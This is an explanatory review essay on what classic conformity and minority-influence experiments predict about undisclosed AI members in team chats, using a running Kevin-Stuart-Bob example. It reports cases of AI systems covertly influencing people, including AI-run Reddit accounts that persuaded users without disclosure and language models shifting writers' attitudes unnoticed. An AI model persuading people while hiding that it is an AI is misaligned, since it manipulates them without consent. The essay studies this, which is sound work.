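# Undisclosed AI teammates and team norms: what the classic conformity and minority-influence experiments predict

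## The question and the terms it needs

An undisclosed AI member is an AI system that takes part in a team whose human members haven't been told it is an AI. For example, Kevin, Stuart and Bob are using a work chat to decide whether to release some software on Friday or wait a week for more tests. Bob is an AI system, but Kevin and Stuart don't know that. They both want to release on Friday. Bob keeps writing that the software hasn't been tested enough, and after ten minutes Stuart begins to waver.

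Social psychologists have studied situations like Stuart's since the 1950s by planting people with scripts in small groups. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known of these experiments, in which students heard everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and many of them went along. Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in Paris, later tested whether one or two planted dissenters could move everybody else. The planted members were nearly always people, and we don't yet know whether the findings also predict what an AI system does in that role. The question is hardest to answer for a lone dissenter whom nobody knows to be an AI.

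Kevin, Stuart and Bob's release date is invented, but their chat is plausible. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) ran ten-minute text discussions in groups of three, gave the members those display names, and did not mention that some of them might be AI. In ordinary workplaces, disclosed AI teammates are the better-documented trend. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that companies are putting AI agents on the org chart, which discloses them as AI.

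### What "hidden" can mean

Bob is *undisclosed* if nobody told Kevin and Stuart that it is an AI, which depends only on whoever set up the chat. Bob is *undetected* if Kevin and Stuart do not pick it out as an AI when asked. Bob's influence is *unnoticed* if Stuart has moved towards Bob's view without realising that Bob influenced him. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

Suppose Kevin guesses from the speed of the replies that Bob is a bot, checks the point about the tests anyway, and writes that it has changed his mind. Bob is still undisclosed, but Kevin has detected it and knows that it influenced him. A few of Asch's participants also grew suspicious of the other people in the room, and the experimenters stopped those sessions and left out the results. Yan and colleagues kept suspicious participants in their study and asked everyone at the end whether each teammate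 was human, AI or "not sure". Participants correctly labelled 30.8 per cent of the undisclosed AI teammates as AI, but they also labelled 27.6 per cent of the human teammates as AI, so many of the correct answers were probably guesses.

An AI member can also go undetected after disclosure. The company may have listed Bob as an agent on the org chart, but Stuart, who joined on Monday and has not opened the chart, assumes Bob is a human colleague. Stuart may still know that Bob talked him out of Friday.

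Influence can go unnoticed even when its source is not concealed. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a paper on composing text with AI suggestions, cites earlier work in which opinionated language models shifted what people wrote and the attitudes they held afterwards. The writers were often unaware of this influence, though the assistant was visible throughout.

The reverse happened on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion, invite argument, and award a symbol called a delta to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, University of Zurich researchers had AI-run accounts post 1,783 comments there over roughly four months, and the comments earned 137 deltas. The users who awarded them knew that an argument had moved them and publicly recorded that.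 They were not told that the argument came from an AI until the forum's moderators announced what they called an unauthorized experiment. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) covers the episode.

People failed to notice influence long before AI. All of Asch's yielding participants underestimated how often they had conformed. Others, who had a truthful partner against the majority, felt warmly towards the partner but denied that the partner was why they held out. In a later experiment on the colour of slides, reported in *Minority Influence and Conversion Behavior in a Perceptual Task* (Moscovici and Personnaz, 1980), no participant admitted to having been influenced. Such denials are weak evidence on their own, because someone who had not been influenced would give the same answer. To show unnoticed influence, an experimenter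 has to measure the change separately and then ask participants about it.

In recent work on AI teammates, Yan and colleagues describe a "social blindspot", a gap between influence and awareness. They measured whether participants knew who was an AI, but did not ask whether participants felt influenced by anyone. Their experiment is therefore about undetected members and does not show whether the influence went unnoticed. A related paper, *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), also uses its terms loosely. It calls undisclosed AI participation "implicit" and then gives writing assistants and recommender systems as examples of AI that may influence people "invisibly", although people who use a writing assistant generally know that it is software.

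### The vocabulary of the human experiments

A *confederate* poses as an ordinary participant but follows the experimenter's script. For example, a student might agree beforehand to name the wrong line. In part of the experiment reported in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard replaced confederates with signal lights. They sat students behind partitions and told each one that he or she was Subject No. 3. Bulbs on a panel then showed what the students took to be the answers of Subjects 1, 2 and 4, but an accomplice was working the switches. Deutsch and Gerard called these imaginary participants "electrical stooges", and they are the closest parallel in the early literature to a teammate that people mistake for a human.

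The two psychologists wanted to distinguish two reasons for going along with others. *Normative influence* is influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another." Stuart is under normative influence if he agrees to wait because he does not want to look careless in front of the team. *Informational influence* is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality." Stuart is under informational influence if he agrees because Bob seems to have read the test logs.

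Their results show that the two kinds of influence can operate separately. Over two series of 18 judgements, students behind the partitions made on average 5.92 errors in the direction of the false answers. The experimenters told other students, also behind partitions, that they belonged to a group and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These students made on average 12.47 such errors. The prize was for accuracy, and the bulbs gave the same information in both conditions, so Deutsch and Gerard attributed the difference to normative influence. Seven of the fifteen students in the group condition, and none in the comparison condition, mentioned without prompting a feeling of obligation to the others.

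Deutsch and Gerard also noted in passing that someone who judges two lines by eye may well give way when a trusted measuring instrument disagrees, but that this influence could hardly be called normative. By that reasoning, Bob could influence Kevin and Stuart through both information and their wish for approval if they took it for a person, but would lose much of the second kind of influence if everyone knew it was an AI. This is an extrapolation from an instrument that only measures to a system that chats and jokes, and people may well care what such a system appears to think of them.

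In *majority influence*, or conformity, an individual moves towards the position of most of the group, as when Kevin and Bob both want Friday and Stuart drops his objection. In *minority influence*, most of the group moves towards the position of one or a few dissenters, as when Bob alone wants to wait and Kevin and Stuart come to agree with him. Minorities lack the numbers that give a majority its normative and informational influence, as Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016) explain in *Minority Influence*, a review of the field. Moscovici argued that minorities can still persuade because a dissenter who holds firm creates a conflict that the others cannot easily dismiss, and in trying to settle it they start to examine the disputed issue itself.

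Changes also differ in depth. *Compliance* is public agreement without private change, as when Stuart types "fine, Friday" but still thinks the release is a mistake. *Conversion* is private change that may not show in public. Stuart might vote for Friday in the chat and, a month later, deciding alone about another product, hold it back for more tests. Moscovici and Personnaz define conversion as a change a person may undergo "without necessarily being aware of the change", which ties it to unnoticed influence. To tell the two apart, researchers ask questions in private as well as in public, after a delay as well as immediately, and about related matters that the dissenter never raised. A study that records only what people type while Bob is present can pick up compliance but will miss most conversion.

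Moscovici expected majorities to produce compliance and minorities to produce conversion. But the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* treats informational influence as normally producing a real change of opinion, as when travellers follow a crowd to the baggage carousel. On that account, a majority that seems well informed can change minds too.

A *team norm* is a shared expectation of how members should behave. Kevin, Stuart and their colleagues have a norm of dissent if they come to expect that somebody will argue against every release date before the team settles it, and find it odd when nobody does. If Stuart changes his mind about one Friday, that is a change in his opinion, not a team norm. *Psychological safety* is members' sense that they can speak up, disagree or make mistakes without the team punishing them. A drop in psychological safety after a single meeting is not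 a new norm either.

### Who is the minority in a group of three

The experiments on undisclosed AI members mostly use triads, or groups of three. Yan and colleagues used three compositions: three humans (3H), two humans and one AI (2H+1AI), and one human and two AIs (1H+2AI). They gave each AI member a supportive or contrarian *persona*, a style and stance to keep throughout the chat. In groups with two AIs, both were supportive, both were contrarian, or there was one of each.

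A group of three answering a yes-or-no question either agrees or splits two against one, and the group's composition alone does not determine who is in the minority.

| Triad | How it splits | Who stands alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3H | Two humans against one | A human |
| 2H+1AI, humans agree | Two humans against the AI | The AI |
| 2H+1AI, humans disagree | One human and the AI against the other human | A human |
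| 1H+2AI, AIs agree | Two AIs against the human | The human |
| 1H+2AI, AIs disagree | The human and one AI against the other AI | An AI |

Two AIs that agree are a majority, and a human who disagrees with them is in much the same position as a student in Asch's experiments, but with fewer opponents. A lone AI can dissent from a human majority only in a team of two humans and one AI (2H+1AI), and only while the two humans agree, so this is the most relevant composition for the question of the hidden dissenter.

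When the humans disagree, the AI can leave one of them outnumbered by siding with the other. Suppose that Kevin wants Friday, Stuart wants to wait, and Kevin writes first. A supportive Bob answers that Friday is a good idea. Stuart now has two opponents instead of one, and the friendlier of the two personas has isolated him. This is worth taking seriously because in Asch's experiments people accepted the wrong answer 3.6 per cent of the time against a single opponent and 13.6 per cent against two. Those experiments used judgements of lines with an obvious right answer, so the figures can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on Stuart. A supportive Bob might also draw Stuart out rather than isolate him, because the instructions for that persona called for questions that invite others to contribute.

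A persona is thus a poor guide to which side an AI member is on. The contrarian AIs had instructions to challenge suggestions and interrupt consensus, and the supportive ones had instructions to affirm ideas and build consensus. Neither set of instructions included an answer to defend, whereas Asch's confederates knew which line to name. Two contrarian AIs may contradict each other as well as the human, while two supportive ones may agree with whatever the human proposes, leaving no minority. The triad can also split three ways when there are more than two options. The tasks that Yan and colleagues set included a dilemma about a self-driving car with three possible answers and a ranking of twelve items, on which all three members could easily differ.

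### Three views and a doubt

Three views of how far the human findings transfer have to be tested against the evidence. The first is that a hidden AI member acts like a confederate, because teammates who take Bob for a person respond as they would to a person who typed the same words. The second is that influence depends on source attribution, meaning what members believe about who or what is speaking, so a suspicion about Bob changes Bob's effect whether or not it is correct. The third is that AI members change teams mainly in ways the conformity experiments did not study, for instance through an unvarying tone of encouragement or criticism, so counting who agrees with whom will miss most of the effect. A sceptic can object to all three that a lone dissenter may have little effect even among humans, which would leave little to transfer.

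## First view: a hidden AI member acts like a confederate

Kevin and Stuart are in much the same position as the students in the classic conformity experiments. They believe that Bob is a colleague, and they have never seen the instructions Bob is following. Unless they notice something odd, they can respond only to what Bob types and to their belief that a person typed it. Both would be the same if an experimenter had paid a student to type Bob's words. On the first view, the results of those experiments should therefore apply to an undetected AI member.

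The confederates in Asch's line experiments did not have to do much. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), the full account of the experiments, lists their instructions. They were told to call out their answers clearly and firmly, and not to argue with the participant, look directly at him or pretend to be surprised by what he said. The first to speak had the answers on a small card, and the others repeated them. One explanation and one rehearsal were enough to start with, though the experimenters later had to correct some who answered too quickly or too quietly. In earlier sessions the confederates had been a little more active, and as far as Asch could judge this made no difference to the results.

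Other experimenters replaced the actors. Deutsch and Gerard used light bulbs, and *The Pressure to Conform* describes a version by the psychologist Stanley Milgram that used tape recordings. The participant found five closed cubicles with coats hanging outside and a sixth open for him. Through earphones he heard what seemed to be the occupants of the other five giving wrong answers. The cubicles were empty, yet participants denied obvious facts in up to 75 per cent of the trials. If people give way to recordings that they take for five strangers, they are probably also susceptible to a language model that they take for two colleagues.

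The argument assumes that the AI types what a confederate would have typed. But Bob has only a persona to keep to and no set answer to give. If Bob changes sides halfway through, or writes three paragraphs where a colleague would write "not sure about this", Kevin and Stuart get a different treatment than a confederate would give them, even if they never suspect an AI.

The comparison with confederates covers only an AI that nobody has recognised. A line of research from the 1990s, known by the slogan "computers are social actors", would extend it to an AI that everybody knows about. Clifford Nass and his colleagues took findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the findings still held. They often did, even though all the participants knew they were using a machine. People rated a computer more kindly when they gave the rating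 on that same computer than when they gave it elsewhere, much as they would be kinder when rating a person face to face. Participants who were told they were on a team with a computer were more open to its suggestions than participants who were not. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) attribute this to habit. They argue that a few social cues are enough to make people apply the rules they have learned for dealing with one another, without stopping to ask whether those rules apply.

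If that is right, Stuart may hesitate to contradict Bob even after he learns what Bob is. But being polite to a computer requires no sacrifice, whereas Asch's students went against what they could plainly see. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024), which summarises 41 experimental articles, also includes a contrary result. In an Asch-type experiment by Beckner and colleagues, participants conformed more to humans than to robots. The first view is therefore better supported for undetected members than for disclosed ones.

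### The line experiment

Asch had one of the confederates recruit each participant by telling him that an experiment on vision was about to start and needed one more person. When he arrived, the others were waiting in the room or the corridor. They left him the second-to-last seat, so that he would hear nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own. Some of them asked the experimenter to repeat the instructions, to seem as new to the experiment as he was.

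The experimenter then showed the group two white cards. One had a single vertical line, and the other had three lines, numbered 1 to 3, one of which was the same length as the single line. The other two were off by between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. Everyone called out a number in turn, and this was repeated with new cards for a total of 18 rounds. The confederates gave the right answer in the first two rounds and four later ones, to seem trustworthy. In each of the other twelve, they all gave the same wrong answer. After about 20 minutes, the experimenter interviewed the participant and explained the deception.

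The 123 students who sat with a majority of confederates got 36.8 per cent of these twelve rounds wrong, compared with 0.7 per cent for the 37 students who judged the lines without hearing anybody else. But individuals in the first group varied widely. Twenty-nine never gave in, and 35 gave in on eight or more of the twelve rounds. So even if the first view is entirely correct, we cannot use it to predict what Stuart in particular will do.

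The result this view borrows from Asch is also more modest than the experiment's reputation suggests. Participants usually gave the obvious correct answer aloud, even when everyone else in the room had given a wrong one. Asch stressed that most answers stayed correct at all three colleges where he recruited. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, an essay on how social psychology came to view people so negatively, criticises textbooks for presenting the experiment as a straightforward demonstration of conformity. He puts the share of independent answers at roughly 68 per cent; in the series of 123 students it was 63.2 per cent.

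Some participants gave in because they quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, which is informational influence. Others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves and tried desperately to hide it, which is closer to normative influence. Still others told Asch that they had not wanted to spoil his results. That last motive has no obvious counterpart in a work chat, so part of the 36.8 per cent may be due to the laboratory setting.

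### Two opponents

Asch's main groups were much bigger than a triad, so the relevant figure for one human and two AIs (1H+2AI) comes from a separate series in which he varied the number of opponents from one to 15. Participants accepted the wrong answer 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. With more than three, the rate stayed between 31.2 and 37.1 per cent. The classic prediction is therefore that a human facing two undetected AIs that agree on a wrong answer will give in about one time in seven on questions they would have got right alone.

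That figure is less reliable than it looks. In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) points out that Asch's 1955 article does not give the number of participants behind each point on the curve, and that Asch's reports are inconsistent about group size. The largest majority is 16 people in one version and 10 to 15 in another. Bond collected 125 experiments with the same line task, but only five used exactly two opponents, because most later researchers accepted Asch's conclusion that three were enough.

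A different experiment with two opponents gave a much higher figure. Baron and colleagues put each of 90 participants with two confederates and asked them to identify people they had seen in pictures. Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that, without a prize, conformity was about as high as in Asch's main groups. A $20 prize for the most accurate participants roughly halved conformity, to 15 per cent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. People who badly want to be right rely more on their own judgement when the answer is clear and more on others when it is unclear.

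A team deciding whether to release software on Friday faces a hard question and cares about the outcome, so 13.6 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high for that team.

In Asch's curve, the second and third opponents also each add more influence than the first, the opposite of what social impact theory, a later formula relating influence to numbers, predicts. One possible reason, which Bond takes from Campbell and Fairey, is that people are used to disagreeing with one other person and become uncomfortable only when a second person says the same.

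### One other dissenter

A majority loses most of its power over a person once one other person disagrees with it. When Asch gave participants a partner who answered correctly, they made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous group.

He then tested whether the partner had to be right. In one variant the majority chose the worst of the three lines, and a single confederate chose one that was also wrong but closer to the correct length. The majority's effect fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were the smaller one. In another variant the majority made the smaller error and the lone dissenter picked the worst line. Errors dropped to 9 per cent, because hearing someone else disagree with the majority, even with a worse answer, made it easier for participants to give the right one.

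A hidden AI dissenter could therefore change a discussion without persuading anyone. Suppose four of the six members of Kevin's team want to release their software on Friday. Stuart privately thinks this is a week too early. Bob announces that the software needs another year. Nobody agrees with Bob, but asking for one more week no longer seems like the awkward position, so Stuart suggests it. On the first view, this should work equally well whether Bob is a person or an undetected AI.

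In a triad, though, nobody can face a majority and have an ally at the same time. If Bob sides with Stuart, only Kevin is left on the other side. An experiment with triads can show what happens when two opponents become one, but it can't separate the comfort of having an ally from the relief of having one fewer opponent. Research on triads may therefore miss the most useful thing a hidden dissenter could do in a larger team, which is to give someone an ally against a majority.

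An ally who changes sides is little help afterwards. Asch had a partner answer correctly for six rounds, during which 18 of 27 participants never gave in to the majority. The partner then joined the majority, and the participants' errors rose to about the level of participants who never had a partner. In another version, the partner left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, and errors rose less than when the partner changed sides.

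An AI with instructions to affirm ideas and build consensus could easily desert someone in this way. It might agree with Stuart that a week's delay sounds prudent, then, after Kevin objects, agree with Kevin that Friday would keep up the momentum. The effect on Stuart is the same as if the AI had been told to abandon him, though whoever wrote its instructions never intended that.

### Do the results still hold?

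Asch's participants were white male American students in the 1950s, so his results may not hold for other groups or for people today. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments with the line task from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants in all. On average, participants went along with the majority on 29 per cent of the rounds in which it was wrong, though single experiments ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. Experiments that used Asch's exact lines and live confederates averaged 25 per cent. The pooled effect size was 0.92, which is large by the usual standards of psychology and means that people under group pressure made almost one standard deviation more errors than people without it.

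Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in countries where people value the group over the individual. In the American experiments, people conformed more when the majority's error was smaller and so harder to be sure of. Team decisions are nearly always less clear-cut than the length of a line, so this result is another reason to expect more influence in a team than in Asch's experiments.

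The effect has declined but not disappeared. In 2021 Franzen and Mader ran the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 participants, each in a room with five confederates. The confederates answered wrongly in six of the ten rounds, and participants followed them 33 per cent of the time. Among other participants, who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the figure was 25 per cent. Without payment, it ranged from 10 to 47 per cent across rounds, so the question mattered a good deal even with the same number of confederates.

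The Bern experiment also included political questions, which are closer to what teams argue about because they have no correct answer. The confederates answered yes in about half of the groups and no in the others. When asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants said yes if the confederates had said yes, compared with 29 per cent if the confederates had said no. The average gap over five such questions was 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader call a conformity rate of 38 per cent and compare with their result for lines.

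But the two figures measure different things. We know that hardly anybody would have been wrong about the lines without the confederates. On the political questions, every participant heard other people answer first, so the 38 points combine a push towards yes and a push towards no. If the two pushes were equally strong, each was worth about 19 points, which is still a large shift for a few strangers to cause by saying one word each. Similar experiments have extended the finding to moral questions. Capuano and Chekroun list one by Kundu and Cummins that found strong conformity on moral dilemmas among 33 students.

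### Groups that type

The main objection to the first view is that most of the participants in these experiments were in a room together. Asch's participants had to say their answers aloud to people who could see them, and some spoke in a low voice or smiled with embarrassment. Kevin, Stuart and Bob only see each other's messages. If conformity comes mainly from not wanting to look foolish in front of others, there should be much less of it in a chat.

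Experiments with booths offer one way to check this. The psychologist Richard Crutchfield, a contemporary of Asch, put each participant in a separate booth with a panel that showed what the others had supposedly answered. Bond compared such experiments with face-to-face ones, adjusting for differences such as the participants' sex, the year and the country. The table gives the average effect sizes against one, two and three opponents, with the number of experiments in brackets.

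| How participants answered | One opponent | Two opponents | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face, in public | −0.17 (2) | 0.44 (1) | 0.86 (25) |
| In booths, others could see the answer | 0.61 (1) | 0.81 (3) | 0.99 (17) |
| In booths, others could not see the answer | 0.40 (1) | 0.66 (1) | 0.99 (5) |

Participants in booths conformed at least as much as those who sat with the majority. They seem to have conformed more against two opponents, although one new experiment could overturn that. Bond and Smith had found a more complicated pattern in the American studies. Face-to-face groups produced more conformity with the lines from Asch's main experiments, and booths produced more with other lines. Bond and Smith suspected that the experiments with other lines also differed in ways that nobody had recorded.

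The participants in booths knew that the others were sitting nearby, so they had more company than Stuart has if he is working from home. Experiments that directly compare meeting in person with communicating by computer are therefore more useful, and Capuano and Chekroun summarise two. Cinnirella and Green ran an Asch-type experiment with 71 students, some face to face and some through computers. The students at computers conformed more than a control group but less than the students who met in person. Kosloff and colleagues had 205 students rate cartoons and also found less conformity online than face to face. Typing does seem to weaken the pressure, but both experiments had too few participants in each condition to estimate precisely by how much.

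Influence in text-based groups can last beyond the conversation. In an experiment by Aramovich and colleagues, also in Capuano and Chekroun's review, 170 students discussed torture in an online chat. They conformed more in public than in private, but the majority still influenced the opinions they gave afterwards. Students with strong moral convictions about torture resisted both in public and in private.

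Two features of a work chat should make up for some of what is lost. First, teammates share a goal, and Deutsch and Gerard found that a prize for the best groups roughly doubled conformity among students who could not see each other. Second, teammates give reasons. Asch forbade his confederates to argue, so his results show the effect of disagreement without arguments. In a work chat, Bob can write that the payment page failed two tests on Tuesday, and Stuart can check.

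When two AIs agree, communicating by text should lower the predicted rate of conformity a little but leave it well above zero. On an easy factual question, the human might give in one time in ten instead of one time in seven. This is a rough guess, but the choice of starting figure matters more than the correction for text, since two opponents produced 13.6 per cent conformity in Asch's experiment and about 30 per cent in Baron's.

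A lone dissenter probably loses more influence in a chat. *The Eyes Have It* (McLeod et al., 1997) compared groups that discussed a decision face to face with groups that did so through computers. People with a minority opinion expressed it most often when they could type anonymously, but their arguments had the most influence on private opinions and on the group's decision when everyone met face to face. An AI would send its message anyway, so it gains nothing from dissent being easier, but its arguments would lose influence in text just as a person's would. The match isn't perfect, because Kevin, Stuart and Bob write under their names. Even so, we should expect a hidden AI in a chat to have less influence than face-to-face results on minority influence suggest.

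### Undetected, suspected and disclosed

Under the first view, undetected AI members should have the same effect as human confederates who type the same things. In a team of one human and two AIs (1H+2AI), when the AIs agree, the human should give in on a minority of clear questions and a larger share of unclear ones. When the AIs disagree with each other, the human should hardly conform at all, because only one member opposes them.

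In a team of two humans and one AI (2H+1AI) where only Bob, the AI, wants to wait, Kevin and Stuart each face one opponent and have one ally. Asch's participants rarely gave in to a single opponent, even without an ally, so the conformity experiments predict that Bob will get almost no public agreement. If Stuart does begin to waver after ten minutes, the explanation would have to come from Moscovici's work on minorities instead. The first view would then add only that Bob should have the same influence as a human minority.

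There is little evidence about an AI that teammates suspect, because Asch stopped the sessions of the few participants who became suspicious. Franzen and Mader asked people at the end what they thought the experiment was about. They excluded three who had recognised Asch's experiment or suspected confederates. Excluding another 24, who had said it was about group pressure or conformity, barely changed the results. This is only mildly reassuring, since some of the 24 may have worked it out afterwards, and a group of that size could behave quite differently without changing the average much.

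In Asch's interviews, many participants who had given in said they had suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first speaker, or victims of an optical illusion. According to Asch, these suspicions "failed to free them at the moment of decision." The parallel is loose, because the participants doubted whether the others were right, not whether they were people. But it makes plausible the first view's prediction that a passing suspicion that Bob is an AI should change little, because Stuart still has to type an answer now, with Kevin reading. If members lost much of their influence when teammates merely suspected them of being AIs, whether or not they were, that would count against the view.

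Once the company has disclosed what Bob is and everyone has taken it in, the comparison with confederates no longer applies, and the view has to rely on the habits that Nass and Moon describe. It predicts that Bob loses some influence but not all of it. Experiments in which the majority were outsiders to the participant, such as members of a different group, give a very rough idea of the loss. Bond and Smith found that in the American studies, conformity was about 0.2 standard deviations lower with such majorities, or somewhat under a quarter of the average effect. Across the studies from all countries, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. People may feel more distant from a program than from students in another group, in which case the loss would be greater.

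Disclosure could reduce the influence of a pair of AIs more than that of a lone AI dissenter, because only the pair gains influence from seeming to agree independently. Bond cites an experiment by Wilder in which several people had less influence when participants thought of them as a discussion group than as unconnected individuals, although they had formed their opinions before any discussion. Two undetected AIs look like two colleagues who have reached the same conclusion separately. When the human learns that both are AIs, perhaps even the same model, they may treat the two opinions as one. On Asch's curve, going from two opponents to one removes about three quarters of the conformity.

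## Second view: influence depends on who people think is speaking

On the second view, people judge a message partly by who they think wrote it, even if they are wrong about the author. Suppose Bob writes "the payment page failed two tests on Tuesday" in two chats. In the first, Stuart thinks Bob is a colleague. In the second, Stuart has come to think Bob is a bot that the company added to raise objections. The message should influence Stuart differently in the two chats. If Stuart wrongly decides that Kevin is an AI, Kevin's influence on him should change too.

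Experiments involving only people, not AI, support this view well. The most convincing ones kept the speaker's words the same and changed only what listeners believed about the speaker.

### Insiders and outsiders

Much of this work draws on self-categorisation theory, which the social psychologist John Turner and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. It starts from the observation that people sometimes think of themselves as individuals and sometimes as members of a group. As Spears (2021) explains in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, a review of the field, we tend to assume that members of our own group see the world much as we do. So when we are unsure about something, we treat their agreement as evidence, and when they disagree with us, we start to doubt ourselves. Outsiders have less of this effect because we don't expect them to see things our way.

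Deutsch and Gerard had distinguished wanting a group's approval from treating other people's answers as evidence. Turner argued that belonging to a group is itself a reason to find its members' opinions informative, so people can privately accept their group's position without wanting to please anyone. On this account, the majority unsettled Asch's participants because it consisted of people with normal eyesight, like themselves, who should have seen the same thing.

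The theory also covers lone dissenters. According to Spears, reviews of the research found that minorities tend to be less persuasive when people see them as outsiders. In an experiment by David and Turner, radical feminists influenced moderate feminists when the experimenters presented both as part of the same sisterhood, but not when they presented the radicals as a separate group. While Bob passes for a cautious colleague, Bob is like the radicals presented as part of the sisterhood. Once Stuart knows that Bob is an AI, Stuart may see Bob as an outsider and be less open to Bob's influence.

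Abrams and colleagues (1990) added group membership to Asch's line task. Knowt's *Abrams et al. (1990)*, a student's study notes, describes the set-up. Fifty psychology students each sat with three confederates, whom the experimenter introduced as either fellow psychology students or students of ancient history. The confederates gave the same wrong answer in nine of the 18 rounds. Some participants then answered aloud, while others wrote their answers privately on a score sheet they were keeping for the whole group, supposedly to free the experimenter to operate the computer.

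People usually quote the result that participants followed the psychologists 58 per cent of the time and the historians 8 per cent. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), a study of conformity among language models, gives these figures and a neutral baseline of 32 per cent. But *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) reports the same experiment as 58 per cent conformity in public and 33 per cent in private.

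The study notes suggest how these accounts fit together. In them, 32 per cent is the average over all participants, not a baseline. They also report that the highest and lowest rates both came from participants who answered aloud, and that there was no significant difference between the two majorities when participants wrote their answers down. So 58 and 8 per cent are probably both rates of public agreement. The arithmetic fits, because if the four conditions were equal in size, the two private ones must have averaged about 31 per cent.

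If that is right, the experiment supports the theory less well than the headline figures suggest. If students had treated fellow psychologists' answers as better evidence, they should have followed them more in private too. Perhaps they just did not want anyone to hear them agree with outsiders. According to Sowden and colleagues, Abrams and colleagues offered another possible explanation, that a participant who writes while everyone else speaks may feel like an outsider and agree less with the group. That could have hidden a private effect.

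In a work chat, every answer is public. If people treat a disclosed AI as Abrams's participants treated the historians, disclosure should reduce public agreement with Bob more than it reduces Bob's private influence. Once Kevin knows that Bob is an AI, Stuart might avoid typing "Bob is right" but still hold back his next release for more tests.

A gap of 50 percentage points is also unusually large, and it comes from conditions with only about a dozen people each. Bond and Smith found a much smaller difference when they pooled the American studies. Capuano and Chekroun list a replication of Asch's experiment with 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, who also conformed more to insiders. In *Peer influence* (2013), 24 people judged displays of dots after seeing somebody else's estimate, and they agreed with insiders only slightly more often (67.8 per cent of trials) than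 with outsiders (65.4 per cent). The experimenters had classified those outsiders as a different type of perceiver or had not classified them at all, which probably meant less to participants than their field of study would have. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but Abrams's figures are a poor guide to its size.

### An ally who could hardly see

People can also discount a speaker from their own group if they think the speaker is in no position to know. A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes an experiment by Allen and Levine (1971) in which the person who disagreed with the majority wore thick glasses and complained that they couldn't see the lines well. Participants still conformed less than they did without such an ally.

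So an ally still helps somewhat even when their opinion is nearly worthless as evidence. The second view implies that an ally with good eyesight should help more. To estimate what Bob loses when people stop trusting its judgement, we would need to know the size of that difference, not just its direction.

Asch's participants likewise benefited from a partner whose answer was even worse than the majority's. An ally seems to help in two ways, by supplying evidence and by making disagreement less lonely. The person with thick glasses could only make disagreement less lonely, while a disclosed AI may be better at supplying evidence. Stuart could believe that Bob has read every test log and still feel like the only person in the chat who wants to wait. In that case, disclosure would remove the kind of support that the person with thick glasses could still give.

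### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

A contrarian AI is much like a human devil's advocate, a group member assigned to argue against the prevailing opinion. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with dissenters who seemed to mean what they wrote. She describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and thought they were discussing a personal injury case with each other by computer. They had to choose the victim's compensation for pain and suffering from eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Nemeth had tested the case beforehand and knew that everybody would choose a low figure. The messages on the screen were prepared arguments displayed by a program. Two members agreed with the participant, and a third, person B, either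 agreed as well or wanted high compensation.

Some participants who saw B dissent believed the dissent was B's own opinion. Others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who thought B was sincere listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they weighed both sides. Those who thought B was playing a role listed more reasons for the low figure they already favoured. Knowing that the dissent was an exercise seems to have made them more one-sided, although a devil's advocate is meant to make people consider other views.

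B's arguments came from a program, so B's sincerity existed only in the participants' minds. This makes the experiment a very close match for an undetected AI dissenter. Nobody in the group needed to hold the opinion for it to have the benefits of sincere dissent, because participants thought a person meant it.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the second experiment. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same dissenting comments in every condition. In one condition, she passed for a sincere dissenter. In the other three, she was a devil's advocate, and the participants either did not know her real opinion, knew that she agreed with the majority, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. The participants then wrote as many solutions as they could.

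Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ significantly on any measure. The most informative comparison is with the advocate who believed her own arguments, because her words and her known opinion were the same as the sincere dissenter's, and the only difference was that somebody had asked her to argue. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a role-player because they can't hope to change that person's mind.

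Nemeth measured how people thought and how many solutions they found, so neither experiment shows that sincere dissenters win more votes. A team can think harder about a Friday release and still go ahead with it. Nemeth had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she tested them, and other researchers have judged the technique more favorably.

In one such study, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey asked 201 employees and managers for their individual preferences, then put them into groups of three that either agreed from the start or had one member who favoured a different option. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than the devil's advocate did. Members' confidence in their choice helped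 explain the effect.

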